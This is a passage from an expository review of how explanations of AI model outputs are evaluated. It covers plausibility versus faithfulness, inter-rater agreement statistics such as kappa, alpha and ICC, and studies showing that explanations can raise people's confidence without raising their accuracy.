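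Jin and colleagues accept this use of plausibility, as a means to better decisions. What matters then is whether explanations look better when the model is right than when it is wrong, and a little algebra shows why. Let h be the doctor's accuracy alone and m the model's. The doctor accepts a share a of the model's right outputs and a share b of its wrong ones. Suppose also that a doctor who rejects an output is right at the usual rate, h. The accuracy of doctor and model together is then

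t = h + m(1 − h)a − h(1 − m)b.

The second term counts cases where the doctor corrects a mistake by accepting the model's output, and the third counts cases where the doctor abandons a correct answer for the model's wrong one. If plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, the doctor accepts right and wrong outputs equally often, so a equals b and the formula reduces to t = h + a(m − h). This always lies between h and m, so the pair can never beat the better of the two. Jin and colleagues prove this as a theorem, and the formula also gives the conditions in their second theorem for when the pair can do better.

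Suppose a doctor is right 80 percent of the time and a model is right 90 percent of the time. If the doctor accepts 95 percent of all the model's outputs and decides the other cases alone, the pair is right 89.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than the model by itself. If the doctor accepts 95 percent of the right outputs but only half of the wrong ones, the pair is right 93.1 percent of the time. Plausibility is therefore valuable when it is lower for the model's wrong outputs, but if every explanation is highly plausible, the doctor just becomes more likely to accept whatever the model outputs.

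*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) gives plausibility a larger role. It argues that explanations should make sense in the user's situation, and reports that users never said they wanted to understand how the algorithms worked. An explanation that is only plausible is probably fine for someone wondering why a shop recommended a pair of boots. But an AI expert interviewed for the paper warned that a false explanation may be "more fatal" in critical medical uses.

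Herrewijnen and colleagues look for a middle way for language models that explain their own outputs. They suggest that doctors treat such an explanation as an argument to examine, but insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. These positions are compatible if the doctor separates claims about the patient from claims about the model. Suppose an explanation reads, "I flagged this case because the right lower lung is cloudy." The doctor can check on the X-ray whether the lung is cloudy, but not whether that is why the model flagged the case.

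Perfect faithfulness is an unrealistic standard. Jacovi and Goldberg note that an explanation simplifies the model and so always loses something, and they want researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular tasks and kinds of input. A hospital could then set a minimum degree of faithfulness and let its radiologists choose among the methods that meet it.

Measuring how faithfully an explanation describes a model is harder for language models than for X-ray models. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a language model's output, and that the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. So if a researcher deletes the words an explanation marks as important and the answer changes, it may have changed for another reason.

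### Students, doctors and butterflies

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether experts favour plausibility over faithfulness. They gave three tasks to 22 computer science students and 22 doctors.

The first task was to tell male monarch butterflies from female ones. Han and colleagues taught the students how to do this (males have black spots on the hindwings and thinner veins) but not the doctors, so the students were the experts. They taught both groups the second task, telling monarchs from viceroys. They taught neither group the third, telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, so the doctors were the experts and the students were lay raters. Creating expertise through teaching was a clever idea, because it separates knowledge of the task from everything else that distinguishes doctors from students.

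Each task had four images. Participants classified each image themselves, then saw a heat map for a model's output and an "F-score" for the map's faithfulness. The score is meant to be the share of slightly altered inputs for which the simple formula behind an explanation gives about the same output as the model. Each score was either very high or very low (such as 0.95 or 0.05), and each map highlighted either a sensible part of the image or an irrelevant one. Participants were told that each image came from a different model and that every model was 97 percent accurate. They then said whether they would recommend the model, on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

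The table gives average differences in these trust scores for the two tasks that had both expert and lay raters. The last row follows from the others but is not in the paper.

| Difference in trust | Butterfly sexes: lay raters (doctors) | Butterfly sexes: experts (students) | X-rays: lay raters (students) | X-rays: experts (doctors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible minus implausible, both faithful | −0.10 | 1.50 | 0.23 | 1.81 |
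| Plausible minus implausible, both unfaithful | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| Faithful minus unfaithful, both plausible | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Faithful minus unfaithful, both implausible | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Unfaithful but plausible minus faithful but implausible | −0.55 | 1.00 | −0.09 | 0.99 |

The last row is the first row minus the third. In both tasks, experts rated the unfaithful but plausible explanation about one point higher than the faithful but implausible one. In the monarch and viceroy task, where both groups were experts, the gaps were 1.58 and 0.95. Lay raters reversed the ranking in the butterfly task, rating the unfaithful but plausible explanation 0.55 points lower than the other, and rated the two about equally in the X-ray task.

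The paper doesn't test these gaps for statistical significance, but its other statistics imply that the experts' gap in the butterfly task is at least 2.5 standard errors from zero and the lay raters' gap at least 1.7. The experts' preference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the lay raters' might be.

Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on plausibility and lay raters base theirs on faithfulness, but the evidence is much stronger for experts. Experts significantly preferred plausible maps in every task, while only one of the eight lay comparisons was significant (the 0.80 in the table). In the X-ray task, the students' trust barely changed whatever they saw. In direct comparisons between experts and lay raters, three of eight differences were significant.

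The paper also misstates its threshold for significance. Because the team ran 36 tests, they divided the usual 0.05 by 36, which gives about 0.0014, but the paper prints 0.0001. The stars in its tables fit 0.0014, so this is probably a typing error. It matters because the one significant lay result has a p-value of 0.00077, which is significant at 0.0014 but not at 0.0001.

Han and colleagues kept experts who had classified all four images correctly, which is reasonable, but their reported filter for lay raters is odd. They say they kept only those who had got all four images wrong. Someone guessing would do that one time in 16, so about one of the 22 doctors who served as lay raters in the butterfly task should have remained. The published statistics instead fit a group of about 20, so the real filter was presumably looser than the one they describe.

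### Were the experts wrong?

Participants were deciding whether to recommend a model, which affects how the reversal should be interpreted. If a faithful map highlights the wrong part of the image, the model has a serious fault, and an expert should reject it. If an unfaithful map highlights the right part, it gives no evidence for or against the model, but the expert still knows that the model is 97 percent accurate, so preferring this second model is sensible. Using the same trust scores to rank explanation methods is harmful, because the method that exposed the fault ranks below the unfaithful one.

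The second row of the table is better evidence of bias. Both maps had very low F-scores, so neither was a reliable guide to the model, and which areas they highlighted shouldn't have mattered. Experts still rated the plausible one about a point higher, a significant difference for every expert group. One doctor wrote that the heat maps were "more important than any F value stats". But experts didn't ignore faithfulness altogether. When the map looked plausible, doctors in the X-ray task trusted the model 0.82 points more if the F-score was high, though this narrowly missed significance.

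The lay raters made a different mistake. In the butterfly task, they followed the F-score, which kept them from being misled by a plausible picture but led them to lean towards a faulty model that relied on the wrong part of the wing. The model's faithful map showed which part it used, but the raters couldn't have known it was the wrong one.

### Lay raters without the score

The lay raters also had a clear faithfulness score for each heat map, which real users rarely get. Han and colleagues supplied the scores with heat maps they had invented and drawn in Adobe Illustrator. Participants only had to read the score and decide how much to care about it, instead of judging faithfulness themselves. Without the score, someone who knows nothing about butterflies would have had no basis for ranking the four explanations.

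Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a test without such a score. They trained some models to rely on signals planted in the images, such as a hospital tag. They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, so the group knew more about AI than most lay raters.

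Participants who had no warning about planted signals gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions, and 3 when they saw any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. When the researchers warned participants about possible signals, only TCAV lowered the median to 2. TCAV measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user names in advance, so it works best for someone who already suspects a particular signal.

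Adebayo and colleagues also found that heat maps often highlighted the tag when the model did not rely on it. A map that highlights a hospital marker may therefore be a false alarm. Evaluators should swap the marker and see whether the output changes before they blame the model.

Lay raters can still be useful if researchers ask them to predict the model's output instead of giving an opinion, because researchers can check those predictions against the actual output. Not knowing what pneumonia looks like might even help, since lay raters can't ignore the heat map and predict the correct diagnosis from their own knowledge.

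## What agreement between raters does and does not show

Researchers who rely on ratings often defend them by showing that the raters agreed. If four radiologists independently give a heat map the same score, the score probably reflects something about the heat map rather than just one radiologist's taste. Many researchers skip this check. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a survey of 135 papers on evaluating computer-generated text, only 18 percent of which analyzed agreement.

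### Agreeing by luck

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which raters gave the same answer. Suppose two radiologists each judge 100 explanations as good or bad, with these results:

| | Second radiologist: good | Second radiologist: bad |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist: good | 80 | 8 |
| First radiologist: bad | 7 | 5 |

The two radiologists agreed on 85 of the 100 explanations, but both called nearly everything good. The first answered "good" 88 times and the second 87 times. If they had assigned those ratings at random, without looking at the explanations, they would have agreed 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 78.12 percent of the time.

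Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It applies when two raters sort items into categories, and it measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) ≈ 0.31.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for anything worse than chance. It is low here because the two radiologists seldom agreed on which explanations were bad. Of the 20 explanations that at least one of them rated "bad", both gave that rating to only five. A hospital that wanted this pair to screen out bad explanations should not be reassured by the 85 percent agreement.

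Haldar and Hockenmaier give a more extreme case, in which two raters each use the same label 95 percent of the time. The raters would agree 90.5 percent of the time by chance alone, so 90 percent agreement is slightly worse than chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier also found that people who had compared pairs of chatbot conversations agreed 82.7 percent of the time, but their agreement was only 0.478 on a scale that corrects for chance.

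Because of this correction, kappa depends on the mix of explanations as well as on the raters. Suppose the radiologists had seen a more even mix, with 43 explanations that both called good, 42 that both called bad and the same 15 splits. They would still have agreed on 85 percent, but kappa would be 0.70. Comparing kappa values from studies with very different mixes is therefore risky.

### Scales, bigger panels and missing ratings

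Plain kappa handles only two raters, and it treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels. Krippendorff's alpha can do both. It also copes with missing ratings, which is useful when each participant sees only some of the explanations. Its formula uses disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

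Observed disagreement is the average gap between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average gap between two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings in the study. Researchers choose how to measure the gap. For categories, any difference counts as 1, while for numbers they often square the difference so that large gaps count more. The two radiologists had an observed disagreement of 0.15. Of their 200 verdicts, 175 were "good", so two verdicts drawn at random would differ about 22 percent of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.15/0.22, or about 0.32, almost the same as kappa.

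Kappa and alpha can give different results when raters have different standards. If one radiologist gives every explanation a 2 and another gives every explanation a 4, kappa is 0 because they never agree and would never be expected to agree by chance. Alpha is close to −1 because they differ on every item, while pairs drawn at random from all their ratings differ only about half the time. A negative alpha can therefore result from one rater being consistently stricter than the other.

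For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the items, as opposed to differences between raters and leftover error. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026), which describes an assistant for maternal health, gives the formula for a common version. It describes a single rater's scores and requires raters to give the same score, not merely the same order. For k raters who all rate the same n items, it is

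ICC = (Q − E) / (Q + (k − 1)E + k(R − E)/n).

Q, R and E are mean squares from the analysis of variance. Q measures how much the items' average scores vary, R measures how much the raters' averages vary, and E measures the variation left over. Suppose a strict radiologist gives three heat maps 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient one gives them 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation between their scores is 1. But Q is 2, R is 1.5 and E is 0, so the ICC is only 2/3, because the constant one-point gap lowers it. If different people rate different explanations, researchers have to use a one-way ICC, which can't separate a rater's strictness from other error.

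Experts' grades can be correlated even when the experts give the same answer different grades. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts graded 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. Their grades had an average correlation of 0.70, but the weighted kappa was only 0.49, and two experts' grades for the same answer differed by almost two points on average.

### How high is high enough?

By Krippendorff's usual thresholds, an alpha of 0.80 supports firm conclusions and 0.667 is the minimum for tentative ones. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) uses the same two cut-offs for "strong" and "moderate" agreement.

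These numbers are conventions, and the adjectives that go with them are nearly useless because papers apply the same one to very different values. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts judging whether technical documents complied with the EU's AI Act reached an alpha of 0.651, which the paper calls moderate but too low for strong conclusions. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) calls 0.50 moderate, and *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) uses the same word for 0.26.

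It is more useful to compare the raters' disagreement with the effect under study. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) had two experts score AI-written research plans from 1 to 7. Plans written with a package of extra tools scored 0.39 points higher on average, but the two experts' scores for the same plan differed by an average of 0.67 points. Yao and colleagues sensibly did not treat the advantage as confirmed.

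The ICC in that study was −0.15. An ICC can fall below zero when the items differ less than the raters do, so a very low value doesn't prove that the raters were careless. The 21 plans they rated may have been similar in quality.

### Why the average of a noisy panel can be reliable

Individual raters can agree poorly and still produce a useful average. Suppose each rating is the sum of how the explanation would score with a very large panel and one rater's personal error, and that different raters' errors are independent. Call the variance of the first part T and the variance of the errors N. The reliability of a single rating is then R₁ = T/(T + N). Averaging k raters leaves T alone but shrinks the error variance to N/k, so the average has a reliability of T/(T + N/k). Written in terms of R₁, this is the Spearman-Brown formula:

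R_k = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁).

If one rating has a reliability of 0.10, the average of five has 0.36 and the average of 36 has 0.80.

The Spearman-Brown formula fits clinical panels well. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), three senior diabetes clinicians rated the same set of counselling replies. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.272 for one clinician and 0.529 for the average of three, as the formula predicts.

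Kawai, Sakashita and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing*, had five pathologists and three other doctors rate language models' explanations of 23 pathology reports. The explanations were meant to help a new resident follow the diagnosis, not to explain a model's output. For the model on which the pathologists agreed most, the ICC was 0.138 for one pathologist and 0.444 for the average of five. For the model on which the other doctors agreed most, it was 0.226 for one doctor and 0.466 for the average of three. Even at the pathologists' highest level of agreement, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that about 25 of them would have to rate every explanation for their average to reach a reliability of 0.80, and few researchers can recruit that many.

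Crowdworkers are easier to recruit in such numbers, which is a good reason to use them. But anything the raters have in common counts as signal in the formula. If they all like long explanations, that preference is part of T, and adding more raters only measures it more precisely.

### How far people agree about explanations

In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) asked 216 Prolific participants to rate explanations of film recommendations. Each participant saw eight explanations in one of five styles and rated them from 1 to 5 on six statements, such as whether the explanation made the system more transparent. Alpha ranged from 0.043 to 0.111, depending on the style.

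About 17 people rated each explanation. If alpha roughly equals the reliability of one rating, the averages had a reliability between 0.44 and 0.68, which is usable for some purposes but not impressive. Some disagreement was inevitable because one statement was that the explanation convinced the participant to watch the film, and people like different films. But participants disagreed most about whether an explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations, the question that matters most for oversight.

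Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, in which 167 Prolific participants rated 85 counterfactual explanations, including some of why a model had classed a mushroom as poisonous. Individual raters agreed poorly with one another. Ratings averaged over about 24 people were more reliable, but their reliability was still modest.

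The study also reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88, which readers could mistake for Krippendorff's alpha. Cronbach's alpha measures whether answers to different questions are correlated. Participants who found an explanation understandable also tended to find it plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying, and to think that the model's prediction was accurate. This may be because all five questions captured one overall impression. A high Cronbach's alpha does not show whether two people had the same impression.

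Specialists don't clearly agree with one another more than other raters do. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict whether intensive care patients will die in hospital. A language model turned the output of two explanation methods into short paragraphs, and four hospital specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, compared 50 pairs of these paragraphs. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.04 on which paragraph better identified clinical concepts, 0.18 on which was more useful in deciding what to do next, and −0.06 on which better conveyed the analysis behind it.

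Ties explain much of this. On the last question, one specialist declared 45 of the 50 pairs a tie and another declared none. Yeo and colleagues point out that when two specialists both picked a side on the clinical concepts, they picked the same side 68 percent of the time. That is only slightly above the 64 percent or so that their totals imply they would have reached if each had distributed their preferences across the cases at random. The chance rate is that high because all four specialists preferred the same method overall.

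The specialists' shared preference still matters. The majority favoured the new method's clinical concepts in 39 pairs and the older method's in only four. Kappa discounts the agreement expected from that shared preference, so it can be near zero even when everyone agrees which method is better overall. The specialists disagreed about which cases were exceptions.

Naagarajan and colleagues found something similar with seven experts, including four control engineers, who rated explanations of automatic controllers for greenhouses, buildings and a chemical plant. On a common set of greenhouse cases, alpha was 0.26 for clarity, 0.12 for accuracy and 0.14 for trust. Yet in direct comparisons, the experts chose the new method over LIME 62 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the question, and over SHAP 67 to 71 percent of the time.

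A researcher choosing between explanation methods therefore needs to know whether the ranking of methods is reliable, which is separate from whether raters agree on each explanation. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) uses alpha for individual items and split-half reliability for rankings. To calculate split-half reliability, researchers divide the ratings into two independent groups and correlate the results.

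*Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (2024) reports much higher agreement, with scores of 0.7 to 0.9 among three legal experts who marked the passages that explained court rulings. But these scores come from machine translation metrics, which compare texts without correcting for chance. If two experts each marked most of a ruling, their markings would overlap heavily whatever their reasons, so the scores can't be compared with a kappa or an alpha.

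### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Everything so far concerns reliability, the consistency of ratings within a pool. Validity is whether the ratings measure what researchers use them to measure. If five radiologists all prefer the lung heat map for the model that relies on the corner label, they agree completely, but their preference is wrong as a judgment of faithfulness.

Something like this happened with the film recommendations. Participants gave the highest average rating, 3.63, to explanations written by a language model that had no information about the user's viewing history or how the recommender had chosen the film, so anything it wrote about either was made up. Participants also agreed most about this style of explanation. They gave the lowest average rating, 3.12, to short explanations based on the recommender's actual path from the user to the film.

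Length may account for part of this result, because participants tended to rate longer explanations higher and the path-based ones were usually a single sentence. The differences in agreement between styles were also small, so they do not show that inventing an explanation makes raters agree. But no one could have told from the ratings or the agreement between raters that the preferred explanations were invented.

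The clearest measurements of the gap between reliability and validity come from news summaries, not explanations. For *SummEval* (2020), 16 systems summarised the same 100 articles. Three experts and five Amazon Mechanical Turk crowdworkers rated each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Two of the experts had written academic papers on summarisation, and the third had written a student thesis on it. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed the scores as part of a study of language models as raters. The ranges below cover the four qualities.

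| | Three experts | Five crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of one rater with the rest of the panel | 0.60 to 0.93 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Reliability of the panel's average | 0.71 to 0.96 | 0.82 to 0.83 |
| Share of variance explained by the system | 0.18 to 0.34 | about 0.01 |
| Share of variance explained by the article | 0.05 to 0.23 | 0.11 to 0.16 |

Both panels look sound judging by the first two rows, yet the correlation between the experts' average scores and the crowdworkers' was only 0.006 to 0.072. Noise in the ratings can't explain correlations this low. The standard correction for noise, which divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two panels' reliabilities, raises the correlation for coherence only from 0.04 to 0.05.

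The last two rows indicate that the crowdworkers responded to something all 16 summaries of an article had in common, perhaps how interesting or easy to follow the story was. Which system had written the summary made no detectable difference to their scores, since randomly shuffled scores would also give a share of about 0.01. A company that used the crowd's ratings to choose a summariser would therefore be choosing almost at random, even though the ratings had excellent reliability.

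The experts' scores varied with the system, which is necessary for ranking systems but doesn't prove that the experts ranked them correctly. Narayanan doesn't claim that either panel was right. Differences in summary length explain little of the variation in the experts' scores between systems, since removing the effect of length lowered the average share of variance explained by the system only from 0.265 to 0.261. *SummEval* also gives examples of factual errors that lowered the experts' scores but not the crowdworkers', although a few chosen examples are weak evidence.

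The comparison also does not isolate expertise. Both panels had the same instructions, but the crowdworkers rated once, anonymously, while the experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first-round scores in the second. Haldar and Hockenmaier analysed the same benchmark and found somewhat more agreement between experts and crowdworkers, with an alpha of up to 0.247 for relevance, still far below Krippendorff's lower threshold.

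Researchers who study explanations could use Narayanan's check. If several methods explain the same X-rays, researchers can calculate how much of the variation in ratings comes from the method and how much from the X-ray. Raters who give high scores to any heat map of an obvious pneumonia may agree closely without helping anyone choose a method.

### Noise or information?

When raters disagree, researchers usually average the ratings, take a majority vote or discard the items that caused the most disagreement. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts that some questions have a single right answer, such as whether a picture contains a bird, but objects to assuming that all do. Some differences between raters are errors, such as those caused by inattention. Others arise because a case is ambiguous, the judgment is subjective or more than one answer is defensible. Plank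 calls these differences human label variation and thinks researchers should keep them as information.

Whether a disagreement between raters means that someone is wrong depends on what they were asked. How faithfully a heat map reflects the model's computation doesn't depend on who rates it, so if two radiologists disagree about its faithfulness, at least one of them is wrong. But the same heat map can help a radiologist and not a nurse. If they rate its usefulness 5 and 1, both can be right, and the average of 3 describes neither person's experience.

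The best evidence for Plank's side comes from ratings of AI replies rather than explanations. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. Agreement was low even though they shared a scoring guide, with ICCs from 0.087 to 0.295, and they disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. In later interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities: safety, keeping the person engaged and respecting their culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging the ratings produces a compromise between incompatible approaches, which may match nobody's idea of good care.

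The psychiatrists gave these accounts after rating, so they may have been rationalising. The disagreement was still systematic in the ratings themselves, because some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. A steady gap like that can produce a negative alpha, and one of the measures had an alpha of −0.203. But a rater can be consistently strict without holding a distinct clinical philosophy. The same is true of a rater who often declares ties, a habit that caused much of the disagreement among Yeo and colleagues' specialists.

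If the same people rate the same items again some weeks later, those who reverse their verdicts were probably unsure or careless the first time, while those who repeat them have stable opinions, even if mistaken ones. Haldar and Hockenmaier recommend collecting these repeat ratings and report that existing benchmarks of generated text have none from human raters.

Plank's main practical request is that researchers publish every rater's scores separately, with information about the raters' backgrounds. The split between experts and crowdworkers came to light only because *SummEval* had published each rater's scores. Of the 13 collections of ratings that Narayanan examined, only *SummEval* allowed the whole analysis. DICES, a collection of safety ratings, also has separate pools of raters who all rated the same items. But a single system produced all the items, so the scores can't show whether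 raters distinguish between systems.

Researchers can also raise agreement by letting raters see one another's scores. The *SummEval* experts had an alpha of 0.41 after their first round, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49, and 0.71 after their second. In the second round, an expert had to recheck any score more than two points away from another expert's if the other two experts' scores were within a point of each other. If all three scores were far apart, all three experts rechecked them.

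Some of the increase must have come from experts correcting slips, which was the purpose of the second round. But *SummEval* acknowledges that seeing the other scores could also pull experts towards the first-round average, and under the rule it is the outnumbered expert who has to reconsider. Suppose two experts overlook an invented fact and give a summary 5 for consistency, while the third notices it and gives a 2. Only the third has to reconsider, and if they change the 2 to a 5, all three experts will agree on the wrong score.

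The second-round scores also violate the Spearman-Brown formula's assumption that errors are independent, so the formula probably overstates the reliability of the experts' average. Researchers who hold a second round should also publish the first-round agreement, particularly if the explanations are for deployment overseers, who will often have to judge them alone.

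## How explanations raise confidence without raising accuracy

An overseer working alone can't average their judgment of an explanation with other people's, so they have to rely on how sure they feel. An explanation can change how sure they feel without making them right more often.

### Confidence, trust, understanding and reliance

Confidence is how likely a person thinks it is that their own answer is right. Trust is their attitude to the system as a whole, and felt understanding is their belief that they know how the system works. These three are separate from one another and from reliance.

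A radiologist may distrust the pneumonia model and still be certain of a diagnosis because the X-ray is clear. A nurse may accept a flag from a system they distrust because checking it would take ten minutes they don't have.

Some researchers prefer to measure what people do, because people misread rating scales. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) uses reliance as a measure of "demonstrated trust". In that study, counterfactual explanations that gave a range of values increased reliance, but those that gave a single value had no significant effect. The increase disappeared when the researchers hid key facts about the case. "Demonstrated trust" is a poor name for reliance, because people can rely on an AI without trusting it, as the hurried nurse would.

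Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus the share of answers that are right. It doesn't show whether people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, so we also need the gap between their confidence when right and when wrong. Suppose a radiologist diagnoses 100 patients with the model's help, gives a percentage confidence each time, and gets 70 right whatever explanation is on the screen. (All the numbers are invented.)

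| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence when right | 75% | 87% | 80% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Average confidence overall | 72% | 84% | 69.5% |
| Overconfidence | 2 points | 14 points | −0.5 points |
| Gap between right and wrong | 10 points | 10 points | 35 points |

The persuasive explanation raises the radiologist's confidence by 12 points, whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. Overconfidence grows from 2 points to 14, and the radiologist is no better at telling which diagnoses are wrong.

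The extra confidence can matter even though no diagnosis has changed. Suppose the hospital gets a second opinion whenever confidence is below 70 percent, and the radiologist has one level of confidence in all right answers and another in all wrong ones. Without an explanation, all 30 wrong diagnoses go to a colleague, but with the persuasive explanation, none do. The hospital could fix this by raising the threshold to 80 percent, but only if it knew that the explanation had added 12 points.

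Raising confidence isn't always bad. A radiologist who is right 90 percent of the time but feels only 75 percent sure should be more confident.

Most of the experiments below can't measure overconfidence in this exact sense, because participants rated their confidence on a five- or seven-point scale, and 4 out of 5 doesn't mean 80 percent. They can only show whether confidence and accuracy change together.

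### Why people might feel surer

One proposed cause is the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises the classic work by Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in which people felt they knew how bicycles and zips worked, but their confidence collapsed when they had to explain them in detail. The illusion is particularly common with mechanical devices and natural processes, according to *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025).

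In 2021, Chromik and colleagues found that people who had seen explanations of an AI model's outputs felt they understood the model but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. The participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding after taking the prediction test.

A doctor using the pneumonia model, for example, may feel familiar with how it works after seeing ten feature-importance lists with "cloudy patch" at the top. But if none of those ten X-rays came from the portable machine, the lists contain no information about the corner label. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warned that giving people more explanatory material might just make a system feel more trustworthy.

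Fluency may also raise readers' confidence. Language models write clear, confident prose, and *Irresponsible Counselors* argues that readers mistake ease of reading for insight and stop checking. This is plausible, but a proper test would vary how well an explanation reads while keeping its content fixed, and none of the experiments below did that.

The simplest proposal is that people respond to the mere presence of an explanation. A placebo explanation looks like a reason but contains no new information. The idea comes from 1970s work by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people accepted an empty excuse for a small inconvenience.

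*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested placebo explanations on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers solving chess puzzles. During practice, an AI assistant recommended moves. One group got no explanations, another got placebos such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got useful explanations such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then solved test puzzles without help.

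Participants who received useful explanations scored significantly higher on the test than those who received placebos, averaging 0.129 versus 0.102 on a measure that rewarded speed and few moves. But the groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the assistant or how much they thought it had explained.

These ratings support only half of the placebo theory. Participants didn't rate useful explanations above empty ones, but they didn't rate empty ones above no explanation either. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. With about 30 people in each group, the survey could also have been too small to detect a moderate difference.

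*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger experiment by the same team, in which 189 Prolific participants chose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming a US state pension. Useful explanations again led to significantly smaller errors than placebos, but participants found both equally satisfying. No participant saw both kinds, so those given placebos had no better explanation to compare them with.

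Earlier studies of placebo explanations had conflicting results. *Beyond Satisfaction* recounts that placebos raised trust in a nutrition app as much as real explanations did, but that in another study people trusted placebos more only if they thought a human had written them. Meaningful and meaningless heat maps also had different effects on confidence in an image task. So people sometimes notice when an explanation is empty.

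Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used language models instead of human readers, so their results are weak evidence about people. The models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use, and mismatched text raised their stated confidence about as much as the real explanation did, with no gain in accuracy. The effect wasn't consistent even for the models. In one of the five tasks, adding the written explanation to the data it described raised average confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, which was not significant.

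### Puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation in *The Persuasion Paradox* by revealing them one at a time. Their 27 participants solved visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of patterns with one panel missing. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heat map. They could change their answer after each step.

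| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (out of 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they also saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. This is the most direct evidence of the effect in people, though confidence rose by only a fifth of a point. Some of that increase may have come from looking at the puzzle a third time. The study can't show how much, because everyone saw an explanation at the last step and no comparison group looked again without one.

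Cohen and colleagues tested 100 participants, 20 in each of five groups, with an AI that was wrong on four of ten puzzles. They measured recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one. People with written explanations recovered from 13 of 80 errors (16.2 percent), while people who instead saw a probability for every possible answer recovered from 30 of 80 (37.5 percent).

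The original paper reported highly significant differences in recovery across the groups. But it gave the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests a copying error. It also didn't separately test explanations against probabilities. The difference may well be real, but these figures don't establish it. The paper has since dropped "persuasion paradox" from its title, which is now *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

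The explanations and the probabilities also gave people different information. A list of probabilities shows which answer came second, which is useful to anyone who doubts the first. The probabilities came from a different model from the one that wrote the explanations.

Overall accuracy depends on accepting the AI's right answers as well as recovering from its wrong ones. People with explanations accepted 84.2 percent of the AI's right answers, against 75.8 percent for people with probabilities, so their overall accuracy was only slightly lower, at 57.0 percent against 60.5. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, those with explanations would be more accurate overall once the AI was right more than about 72 percent of the time. They might not, but which display is better clearly depends on how often the AI is wrong.

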